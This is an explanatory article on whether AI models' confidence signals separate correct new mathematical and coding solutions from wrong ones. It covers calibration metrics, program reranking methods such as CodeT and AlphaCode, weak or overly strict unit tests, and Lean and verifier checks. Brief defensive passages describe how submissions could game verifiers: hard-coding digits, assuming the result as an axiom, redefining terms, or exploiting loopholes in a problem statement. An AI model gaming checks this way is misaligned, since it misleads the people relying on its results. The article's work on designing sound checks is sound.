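# Does an AI system's confidence tell correct new solutions from wrong ones? Evidence from mathematics and code

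## What counts as confidence, correctness and a check

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They can write mathematical proofs and computer programs, and a few of these solve problems that nobody had solved before. Many others fail, but they tend to sound as confident as the correct ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) write in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that any mathematician who has tried these systems on research has been offered a "wonderful insight" and found, several hours of work later, that the problem was no closer to a solution.

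Someone who receives a solution from an AI system has to decide how much to trust it before anyone has checked it, and often whether it is worth checking. A number expressing the model's confidence would help with both decisions if correct solutions got higher numbers than wrong ones. Mathematics and programming are the best fields for testing whether they do, because a computer or a group of experts can usually determine eventually whether a solution works. The most interesting solutions are novel ones, meaning correct answers, programs or proofs that the model could not have copied from an existing source.

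Testing confidence requires a confidence score for each solution and a verdict on whether the solution was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) already supply both. But they found no figures on how well confidence matched success in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

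### Where a confidence figure comes from

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports when asked, and it is the easiest confidence figure to get. A typical request, from *Beyond Calibration* (2026), is to "reflect on your confidence in the correctness of your answer (0-100%)". This works with any model, including commercial ones that expose only their text. However, the number can change with the wording of the request. A bad number is also hard to interpret, because the model may have no usable information about its own reliability, or it may have that information and express it badly.

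Model likelihood requires no question. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula gives long texts tiny probabilities. For example, a program of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.006. Researchers therefore often correct for length by using $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is 0.95 in this example, or its logarithm, the mean log-probability. More seriously, each factor measures how likely the next token is, not whether the finished argument is true. A false proof in conventional language can therefore get a higher probability than a correct proof that takes an unusual route.

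Internal confidence comes from the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Researchers collect activations from many answers already marked right or wrong and train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict the mark from the activations. The probe can then estimate whether a new answer is correct without the model having to state its confidence.

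These signals overlap but are not interchangeable. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals researchers can access. They did this at the token just after the answer, before the model writes its confidence rating. Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised the rating, and adding one typical of low-confidence answers lowered it. The activations at that token also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This model's stated confidence therefore seems to reflect some evaluation of the answer, beyond how probable its tokens were. The main experiments used short trivia answers and suppressed written reasoning, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to a ten-page proof.

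### Confidence before and after an attempt

"Can I solve this?" and "is this solution right?" are different questions, and studies of confidence do not always keep them apart. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as two probabilities. Let $c = 1$ mean that the answer is correct, $x$ the problem, $z$ the model's written reasoning and $\hat{y}$ its answer. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

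Suppose a model solves a problem in three tries out of ten. The right confidence before each attempt is 0.3. After the attempts, an ideal judge would assign confidence near 1 to the three correct solutions and near 0 to the other seven. Confidence before an attempt can therefore help someone choose which problems to spend money on, but it can't be used to pick the correct proof out of ten proofs of the same theorem. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam collects confidence along with each answer, while Khaitan and colleagues gathered forecasts on open conjectures in geometric analysis before the attempts.

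*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 1,800 samples in each of several domains and found that the later estimate was better, as one would expect, since the model can then refer to its own work. The improvement was generally modest and was largest in mathematics, but the estimates remained imperfect in every domain.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), distinguished two kinds of confidence. The researchers asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true, P(True), and trained them to predict from the question alone the probability that they knew the answer, P(IK). The models did well at both, but P(IK) was poorly calibrated on kinds of question absent from its training.

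### Four ways to check a solution

The verdict on correctness is itself a measurement, and it can err by accepting a wrong solution or by rejecting a right one.

**Unit tests** are the usual check for code. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem has two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that what already worked still works. Passing shows only that the code behaved properly on the tested inputs.

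*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 proposed changes passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Across the benchmark, Yu and colleagues used language models to help write stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 changes that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.78%. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because a generated test can check for a detail that the task didn't require, although the procedure included a step to remove such tests.

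Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed working code because they required implementation details that the task description left out. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. Adding tests can reduce the number of wrong programs accepted, but it can't fix tests that are too strict, and each new test may reject a correct program.

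**A verifier program** checks a mathematical object by a fixed rule. For example, if the task is to find a graph with certain properties, the program checks each property. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems built around such programs. When the task is to construct an object, the check is exact as long as the program has no bugs. Other problems ask for an exact formula for a number known only approximately, and the program accepts a formula that matches the reference value to as many as 20 digits. Such a match is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof. A submission could also cheat by typing in the digits, so HorizonMath uses a language model to screen for this. This model is a validator, meaning a language model that judges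 an answer without access to a known correct one, and it can make mistakes.

**Lean** is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step, and a large shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe the precautions needed when a proof's author might be trying to cheat. A submission might assume the result as an axiom, prove a theorem that only resembles the target, or redefine a term so that the target becomes trivial. Their checker, Comparator, compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

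After these checks, an error in the logic is very unlikely. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the problem mathematicians meant. The kernel cannot check whether the two match, a property called statement faithfulness. Khaitan and colleagues add that Mathlib lacks many of the concepts of their field, so some of their formal proofs explicitly assume geometric facts and establish the result only if those facts hold. A model's correct argument also counts as a failure if the model cannot formalize it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on theorems that Mathlib does not contain.

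**Expert referees** can read any proof, formal or not. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions in the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Referees can recognize when a flawed proof is repairable and judge whether a proof addresses the problem posed. They can also overlook a gap in a fluent argument or lose patience with a correct but obscure one. Refereeing is slow and must be repeated for each new system.

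### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Finding a graph with a list of unusual properties may take years, while confirming that a given graph has them may take a computer seconds. Wang and colleagues call this the generator–verifier gap, and they chose their problems because they have it. Computational complexity theory gives a reason to expect such gaps, since for many kinds of problem nobody knows a quick way to find a solution, though a proposed one is quick to check. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests that the same theory may explain the common observation that language models judge answers better than they produce them.

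Most open problems in mathematics have no gap of this kind. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that they call for a proof of a general statement, with no object to give to a verifier program. Even where an object would settle the problem, such as a graph with certain properties, a program can confirm that a submitted graph has them, but years of failed submissions do not show that no such graph exists. Lean makes checking easy for a wider range of problems, once someone has done the formalization.

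When checking a solution takes almost no effort, one can ignore the confidence figure and check everything. The figure would be most useful for long informal proofs that take an expert weeks to read, but researchers have the fewest verdicts on such proofs to test it against.

### Three measures, and why they disagree

For $N$ solutions, let $p_i$ be the confidence in solution $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the solution turned out to be correct and 0 if it turned out to be wrong.

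Calibration error, usually abbreviated ECE, asks whether the numbers mean what they say. One sorts the solutions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and compares, within each group, the average confidence with the share of correct solutions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model with an error of zero is right on 70% of the solutions that it rates at 0.7.

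The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Rating everything at 0.5 gives 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a handy reference point.

AUROC looks only at order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution, $x^+$, received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, $x^-$, with ties counting one half:

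$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(p(x^+) > p(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(p(x^+) = p(x^-)\bigr)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions, of which two are right. In one case, it rates the two right ones at 0.9 and the eight wrong ones at 0.8. Every right solution outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, but the calibration error is high, at $0.2 \times |1 - 0.9| + 0.8 \times |0 - 0.8| = 0.66$. In the other case, the model rates all ten at 0.2. Since 20% are right, the calibration error is zero, but the ratings don't help anyone find the two right solutions.

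| Ratings of the ten solutions | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ones 0.9, wrong ones 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.514 | 1.0 |
| All at 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The uninformative ratings get a much better Brier score, so a good Brier score alone is not evidence that confidence can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Calibration error also depends on how the ratings are grouped. Putting 0.8 and 0.9 in one group lowers the error from 0.66 to 0.62.

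Researchers disagree about whether calibration or separation matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures separation, less useful in deployment, because a user who sees "80%" needs such answers to be right 80% of the time. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would put separation first. Yona and colleagues have the better case when the goal is to tell correct new solutions from wrong ones. If some checked solutions show that "0.9" from a model means right and "0.8" means wrong, one can relabel the numbers, but relabelling can't separate ten solutions that all carry the same number. Calibration matters most to a person who has a single proof and nothing to rank it against.

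Confidence seldom separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and an imperfect separation can force a model to withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. If the model abstained when its confidence was low, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce the error rate among the answers it gave to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. Yona and colleagues studied factual questions, which a model usually answers correctly. Filtering is harder on open mathematical problems, where a model is usually wrong.

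### What a filter does when most solutions are wrong

The base rate is the share of all attempted solutions that are correct. Suppose it is 5%, and a filter passes 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, the filter passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the 140 it passes are correct. Treated as a confidence score with two values, this filter has an AUROC of 0.9, which most published confidence methods do not reach. If the base rate were 50%, 90% of the solutions passed by the same filter would be correct.

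The same arithmetic applies to checks. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured how often wrong programs passed every test on a sample of 300 problems. The average was 8.27%, and extra generated tests cut it to 2.11%. If the 10% above were 8.27% and nothing else changed, about 36% of the solutions that pass would be right. At 2.11%, about 69% would be. These rates are shares of wrong programs, whereas the 19.78% that Yu and colleagues report is a share of programs that passed, so it would change with the base rate even if the tests stayed the same.

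### Correct, new, and an answer to the question

A solution can be correct without being new. A model trained on much of the mathematical literature may reproduce a published proof, perhaps one that the people who posed the problem did not know of. Using open problems guards against copying, because there is no complete solution to copy. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may still lack significant new ideas, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small variation on a known method, and that it can take experts some time to tell whether this has happened. Lean and unit tests cannot help them decide, because both accept copied solutions as well as original ones.

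A correct, new solution can still fail to answer the intended question. One problem in the study by Khaitan and colleagues allowed a parameter to equal zero, and at zero the equation imposed no real condition. The model correctly answered the question as written, but its answer was useless for the intended question. A verifier program can likewise check for something other than what was intended. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used a program-writing AI system to search for mathematical constructions, leaves the mathematician to design a scoring program that reflects the intended mathematics.

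This ambiguity also affects confidence scores. If a model gives 0.9 to an answer that exploits a loophole, its confidence was right when the answer is judged against the formal statement, but wrong when the person who asked is the judge. An AUROC therefore depends on which of these properties the checkers used to mark solutions as successes.

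## Ranking candidate programs by model likelihood or by running them

Language models choose each token partly at random, so repeating one request can produce a hundred different programs. Some may be correct even when most are not. A programmer usually wants to see one program, and programming contests penalize wrong submissions, so the system has to choose before anyone checks its work. It scores each candidate program $y$ for the task $x$ with a function $R(x, y)$ and submits the candidate with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so choosing this way tests separation rather than calibration.

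*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) sorts existing scoring functions into four families. They score a program by its likelihood under the model, its similarity in meaning to the task description, its behaviour when run, or a language model's judgment of it. Likelihood and execution have been studied the longest.

### Likelihood as a score: Codex

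OpenAI trained Codex, a version of its GPT models, on Python code from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, to test it. Each task gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A program counts as correct if it passes the task's unit tests (7.7 on average). The researchers wrote the tasks by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems, though they note that this does not guarantee that a task is new.

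The tasks vary greatly in difficulty. A single Codex sample had a 90% chance of passing when the task was to add one to every number in a list, but only a 0.5% chance when the task was to undo a simple scrambling of a text. On the harder task, a hundred samples contain at least one passing program about 39% of the time ($1 - 0.995^{100}$), and the scoring function then has to pick it out from about 99 failures.

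Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes. They generated $n$ programs for each task (200 in the paper), counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated how often a random choice of $k$ programs would include one of those:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Their main comparison of selection methods used Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions.

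| How Codex-S's program was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A single sample | 37.7% |
| The sample with the highest mean log-probability out of 100 | 44.5% |
| Any sample out of 100 that passes the unit tests | 77.5% |

Likelihood clearly carries some information about correctness. Picking the program with the highest likelihood scores 6.8 percentage points higher than generating a single sample, and an average of 11.6 points higher than picking at random from the same set of samples. Random picking is probably the weaker baseline because getting varied programs requires sampling more randomly, which makes each program worse on average.

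The 77.5% is a ceiling, since it comes from choosing programs with the same tests used to grade them, which no one could do in practice. It equals the share of tasks for which at least one sample passes. The 33-point gap between the last two rows represents about 54 of the 164 tasks. On each of these, Codex-S wrote a passing program but assigned a higher likelihood to a failing one.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that ranking programs by total log-probability, without correcting for length, could be slightly worse than picking at random. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) explains that total likelihood typically favours shorter programs. For example, a wrong program of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.12, while a correct program of 60 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total of only about 0.05. Ranking by mean log-probability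 per token would put the correct program first.

Candidates can also be ranked by how probable the task description is, given the program. OpenAI trained a second model to write descriptions of code and used it to score candidates this way. This ranking beat random choice but did worse than ranking by mean log-probability.

### Why common-looking code scores well

A language model learns to predict the code that people have written. Chen, Tworek and colleagues say that Codex therefore produces code as similar as possible to its training data, even when it could do something more helpful. They tested this by putting subtle bugs into the code that Codex was asked to continue. Codex then wrote worse code than it was capable of, because buggy code tends to follow buggy code. Instructions to write correct code did not remove the problem.

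An unusual approach can lower a correct program's likelihood much more than a bug lowers a conventional program's. Suppose a conventional program has 50 tokens. The model gives 49 of them probability 0.95, and the remaining one, a "<" that should have been "<=", gets 0.4 because programmers often write either. The length-corrected likelihood of this wrong program is 0.93. A correct program of the same length that uses a rare algorithm might have 47 tokens at 0.95 and three at only 0.02, where it departs from the usual route. Its length-corrected likelihood is 0.75.

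These numbers are invented, but they show why likelihood can work on routine tasks, where the familiar program is usually right, and still be a poor guide to new solutions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) compared programs by DeepMind's AlphaCode with human solutions to the same contest problems. AlphaCode's programs resembled human code more closely on easy problems, and four programs were identical to human code.

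How well likelihood ranks programs also depends on the model. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) compared likelihood on HumanEval with scores based on how much of a program's vocabulary appears in other samples. It used mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the top-ranked program is correct, 1/2 when the first correct program comes second, and so on. With one Codex model the two approaches were close, at 0.604 for likelihood and 0.615 to 0.633 for the shared-vocabulary scores. With another code model, likelihood scored only 0.29, against 0.479 to 0.503. However, counting shared words penalizes unusual code, because two programs can do the same thing with hardly a word in common, and only running or analysing them shows that they agree.

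### Grouping programs by what they do: AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaCode, a system that relied on running candidate programs to choose among them. It solved programming contest problems, each of which comes with a long description and a few example inputs and outputs. A submission counts as correct if it passes a larger set of hidden tests. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and could submit ten.

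The first step was to run every program on the published examples and discard those that failed. This removed more than 99% of the samples but could still leave thousands. On about 10% of the problems, no sample passed the examples.

In the second step, AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs by behaviour. A separate model wrote new test inputs, without the correct outputs, and programs that produced the same outputs on all these inputs went into one cluster. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

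Without the filter, generating more programs did not help, because ten random picks from a million are no better than ten from a thousand. With the filter, the largest model solved 31.8% of 117 validation problems, and clustering raised this to 34.2%, a gain of about three problems. For a smaller model, clustering made no difference with a thousand samples per problem but added about four percentage points with a million. Even with both steps, the results fell far short of what perfect selection would have given.

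These solutions can reasonably be considered new. All the training data was published before the validation problems, and Li and colleagues found that copying whole solutions from the training set would not have solved any of them.

Ranking by likelihood penalizes unusual code, and clustering removes much of that penalty. AlphaCode groups programs by their outputs, so a correct program that uses a rare algorithm joins the same cluster as the conventional correct programs. But if it is the only correct program, it is in a cluster of one, and AlphaCode tries every larger cluster first, including clusters of programs that share the same mistake.

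### Agreement between programs and tests: CodeT

AlphaCode's extra inputs came without answers, so they could show that two programs disagreed but not which was right. CodeT, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, developed at Microsoft, has the model guess the answers too. The procedure is as follows:

- The model writes many programs for the task, typically 100.
- The same model writes up to 500 tests, each with an input and an expected output. Some of these tests will be wrong.
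- CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
- Each group gets a score equal to the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. CodeT submits any program from the group with the highest score.

A group's score is $|S_x|\,|S_y|$, where $S_x$ is the set of programs in the group and $S_y$ is the set of tests they pass. The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance.

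Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. A model writes six programs and five tests. Four of the tests are right (2024 and 2000 are leap years, 2023 and 1900 are not), and one wrongly has 2100 as a leap year.

| Rule that the programs follow | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
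| The correct rule | 3 | 2024, 2023, 1900, 2000 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Divisible by 4 | 2 | 2024, 2023, 2000, 2100 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | 2024, 2023, 1900 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

CodeT picks a correct program even though one of the tests is wrong, but a small change would reverse the result. If one of the three correct programs had used the simple "divisible by 4" rule instead, the correct rule would score 8 and the simple one 12, and CodeT would submit a wrong program. If the model had also replaced the faulty test with two correct ones, checking that 1800 and 2200 are not leap years, the two programs that were still correct would pass six tests and score 12, while the three wrong ones would pass three and score 9. CodeT can therefore select a correct program when most are wrong, but only if the model's tests correctly check the part of the problem that most of its programs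 miss.

Ranking groups of programs by the number of programs times the number of tests passed chose correctly on one HumanEval task and wrongly on another. The first task asked whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, while 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226. Counting only tests would have chosen the wrong group, but the product chose the right one. The second task asked for the sum of the first and last values in a list, but its wording could also mean the sum of all the values from first to last. Four programs with the wrong reading passed 138 tests and three with the right reading passed 158, so the wrong group had the higher product, 552 to 474.

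With code-davinci-002, the strongest model tested, a single random sample solved 47.0% of HumanEval. AlphaCode-style clustering raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%. CodeT's results depended on the quality of the tests. With CodeT, the weaker model CodeGen solved 36.7% using its own tests and 47.7% using tests written by code-davinci-002.

CodeT's results are less favourable on the harder benchmarks, APPS and CodeContests, which are collections of problems from coding websites and contests. The table gives the results for code-davinci-002. Its last column, calculated from those results, is the share of the gap between a random sample and perfect selection that CodeT closed.

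| Benchmark (samples per problem) | Random sample | CodeT | At least one passing sample | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (100) | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| APPS, introductory (50) | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
| APPS, interview (50) | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 17% |
| APPS, competition (50) | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| CodeContests (1,000) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |

CodeT closed the largest share of the gap where random samples were already often right. It did little better than chance on the competition problems, where correct programs are rare and a good selector would be most valuable. The rows are not strictly comparable because the numbers of samples differ, but the pattern fits the method's assumptions. When a model interprets a problem wrongly, its programs are wrong in similar ways, and its tests contain the same error.

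The failures that Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined by hand support the same conclusion. On 53 HumanEval tasks, a weaker Codex model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. They attributed about 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, overlooked special cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model failing to understand the description.

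LEVER, a later method, combines execution with likelihood. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) describes LEVER as training a separate model to judge correctness from the task description, the program and the result of running it, then using those judgments to rerank the samples. Unlike CodeT, it needs training examples already marked right or wrong. Including likelihood in the final score also brings back some of the bias towards familiar code. For example, if the score is the product of the two signals, an unusual program with a likelihood of 0.02 and a 0.9 chance of being correct scores 0.018. A conventional program with a likelihood of 0.3 and only a 0.2 chance of being correct scores 0.06 and ranks higher.

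### Newer ways to measure agreement

The sizes of these gains are specific to models from 2021 and 2022. In 2023, GPT-4 passed HumanEval's original tests on 88.4% of tasks with a single program per task, which leaves little room for any selection method to improve results on that benchmark. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use the same signals, often several in the same study. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) collected token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement for generated programs. It counted two programs as agreeing only if both gave the same results on 100 test cases sampled from the model.

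*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) asked models how confident they were that a HumanEval program would pass all its tests. This stated confidence is a forecast of the test result, and a model could reasonably be confident that a program will pass weak tests while doubting that it is correct. The study also measured the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Like likelihood, entropy depends on how the model wrote the program, not on what the program does when run.

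Much recent work tries to find better ways to compare programs' behaviour. *Semantic Voting* (2026) asks a language model to plan inputs by category of behaviour, then groups programs whose outputs match exactly on every input. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on variables that stand for many possible inputs at once. A solver can then look for an input on which two programs differ, so the comparison doesn't depend on choosing the right test in advance. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's approach by using agreement with the generated programs to discard invalid tests.

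However precisely one measures agreement, it gives better evidence of error than of correctness. *ExeCRE* (2026) discusses an earlier result of this kind, that disagreement between programs sets a minimum for their error rate. The argument is short if a task has one right output for each input. Let $e$ be the probability that a sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input, and let $d$ be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs. Whenever they differ, at least one is wrong, so

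$$d \le 2e, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad e \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

If two samples disagree 30% of the time, the model is wrong at least 15% of the time. Agreement gives no similar bound, because all the programs might make the same mistake. ExeCRE uses agreement cautiously. It estimates the reliability of each candidate, and if none scores above a threshold, it uses none of them as a reference for generating further tests.

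A language model acting as judge might catch a shared mistake that execution misses. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, which deals with code for designing computer chips, reports that earlier systems combining the two made the judge's opinion depend on the execution results, and that this hurt performance in its experiments. One possible reason is that a judgment based only on test results cannot separate two programs whose results are identical. A judge that reads the code independently might separate them, though its errors may resemble those of the model that wrote the programs.

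### Weak tests accept wrong programs

All the percentages above count a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, examined how often HumanEval's tests were too weak. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 interesting inputs per task, then altered these automatically, for example by changing a number by one or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. They took the expected outputs from reference solutions they had rewritten and checked. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1.

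GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the new ones, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed was wrong. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returned the elements common to two lists in sorted order. The program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose the mistake. The new tests also changed the ranking of models. WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied with ChatGPT at 73.2% on the original tests, but led by 64.6% to 63.4% on the new ones.

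Li and colleagues had estimated a higher rate the year before. From each of several benchmarks, they took 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and inspected one passing program for each. Of these programs, 30% were wrong on HumanEval and 60% on APPS. For their own benchmark, CodeContests, they generated additional tests and dropped problems that had too few tests, which reduced the rate from 62% to 4%. However, another 42% of the accepted CodeContests programs were correct but too slow, so they would have failed in a real contest.

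The estimate for HumanEval was twice as high as the one for GPT-4, perhaps because a weak model was given many attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that generate programs until one passes. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept programs and the larger set from Liu and colleagues to check whether the accepted programs were correct.

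For a single task, let $p$ be the probability that a sampled program is correct, and $q$ the probability that it is wrong but passes anyway. If every correct program passes, the first program to pass is correct with probability

$$a = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.02$, the accepted program is right about 71% of the time, whether the system can make a hundred attempts or a million. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will do better however many attempts the weaker one gets. Stroebl and colleagues found that, in practice, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, and several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

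Across many tasks, the results can get worse with more attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.01$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.03$. A program that passes on the first attempt very probably comes from an easy task and is right about 95% of the time. If the first pass comes on the twentieth attempt, the task is almost certainly hard, and the program is right only 25% of the time. The number of failures before a success is therefore a useful confidence signal, and it is easy to record.

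Stroebl and colleagues also gave wrong programs a cost. A correct program earned 1 point, an accepted wrong one lost $C$ points, and returning nothing scored 0. Submitting is then worthwhile only if

$$a - C(1-a) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

At $C = 4$, an accepted program has to be right more than 80% of the time. In the experiments at this value, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computing time. At higher values of $C$, the best number could be zero, meaning that the system should abstain from the start. Wrong programs accumulated at very different rates across models, and the researchers could not explain why.

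This ceiling comes from the tests, not from sampling. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof has $q = 0$, so more attempts can only help. For ordinary programs, a second signal could be useful after the tests, because the wrong programs that passed tended to be worse in other ways too, and followed naming and formatting instructions less often than the correct ones.

### Flawed tests reject right programs

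Tests can also fail a correct program because the reference solution is wrong. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st day of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets. None of the original tests used such a date, but anyone who had generated tests from that solution would have marked correct programs as wrong.

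Unclear task descriptions cause similar problems. Stroebl and colleagues mention a HumanEval task where some programs stop with an error when given an empty list, but the extended tests expect them to return an empty list. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed the same problem in a larger benchmark.

Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected programs less of a problem than wrongly accepted ones, because a system can keep sampling until another correct program passes. This is reasonable when the goal is working code, but less reassuring when the goal is to find new solutions. If a test depends on details of the usual approach, it will reject a correct program that takes a new approach, and the system will keep sampling until it produces a program that takes the usual one.

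Both kinds of test error can also make likelihood look like a better signal than it is. Suppose a model writes two conventional programs with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8, and two unusual ones with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5. Only the programs at 0.8 and 0.6 are correct. Each has a higher likelihood than the wrong program at 0.5 but a lower one than the wrong program at 0.9, so the true AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Now suppose weak tests accept the wrong program at 0.9 and an overly strict test rejects the correct program at 0.6. The tests then label both conventional programs correct and both unusual ones wrong, so the measured AUROC is 1.

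## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used benchmark, models are asked to state their confidence in every answer. Measuring likelihood or agreement between programs doesn't require this. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released HLE in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are mathematics.

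One computer science question describes two counters on neighbouring points of a network. At each step, a randomly chosen counter moves to a random neighbour of the other counter. The model has to choose which of five classes of network always makes all possible positions of the counters equally likely in the long run.

### Questions that leading models had failed

Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), competing for $500,000 in prizes. Each question first went to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this filter and went on to human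 reviewers.

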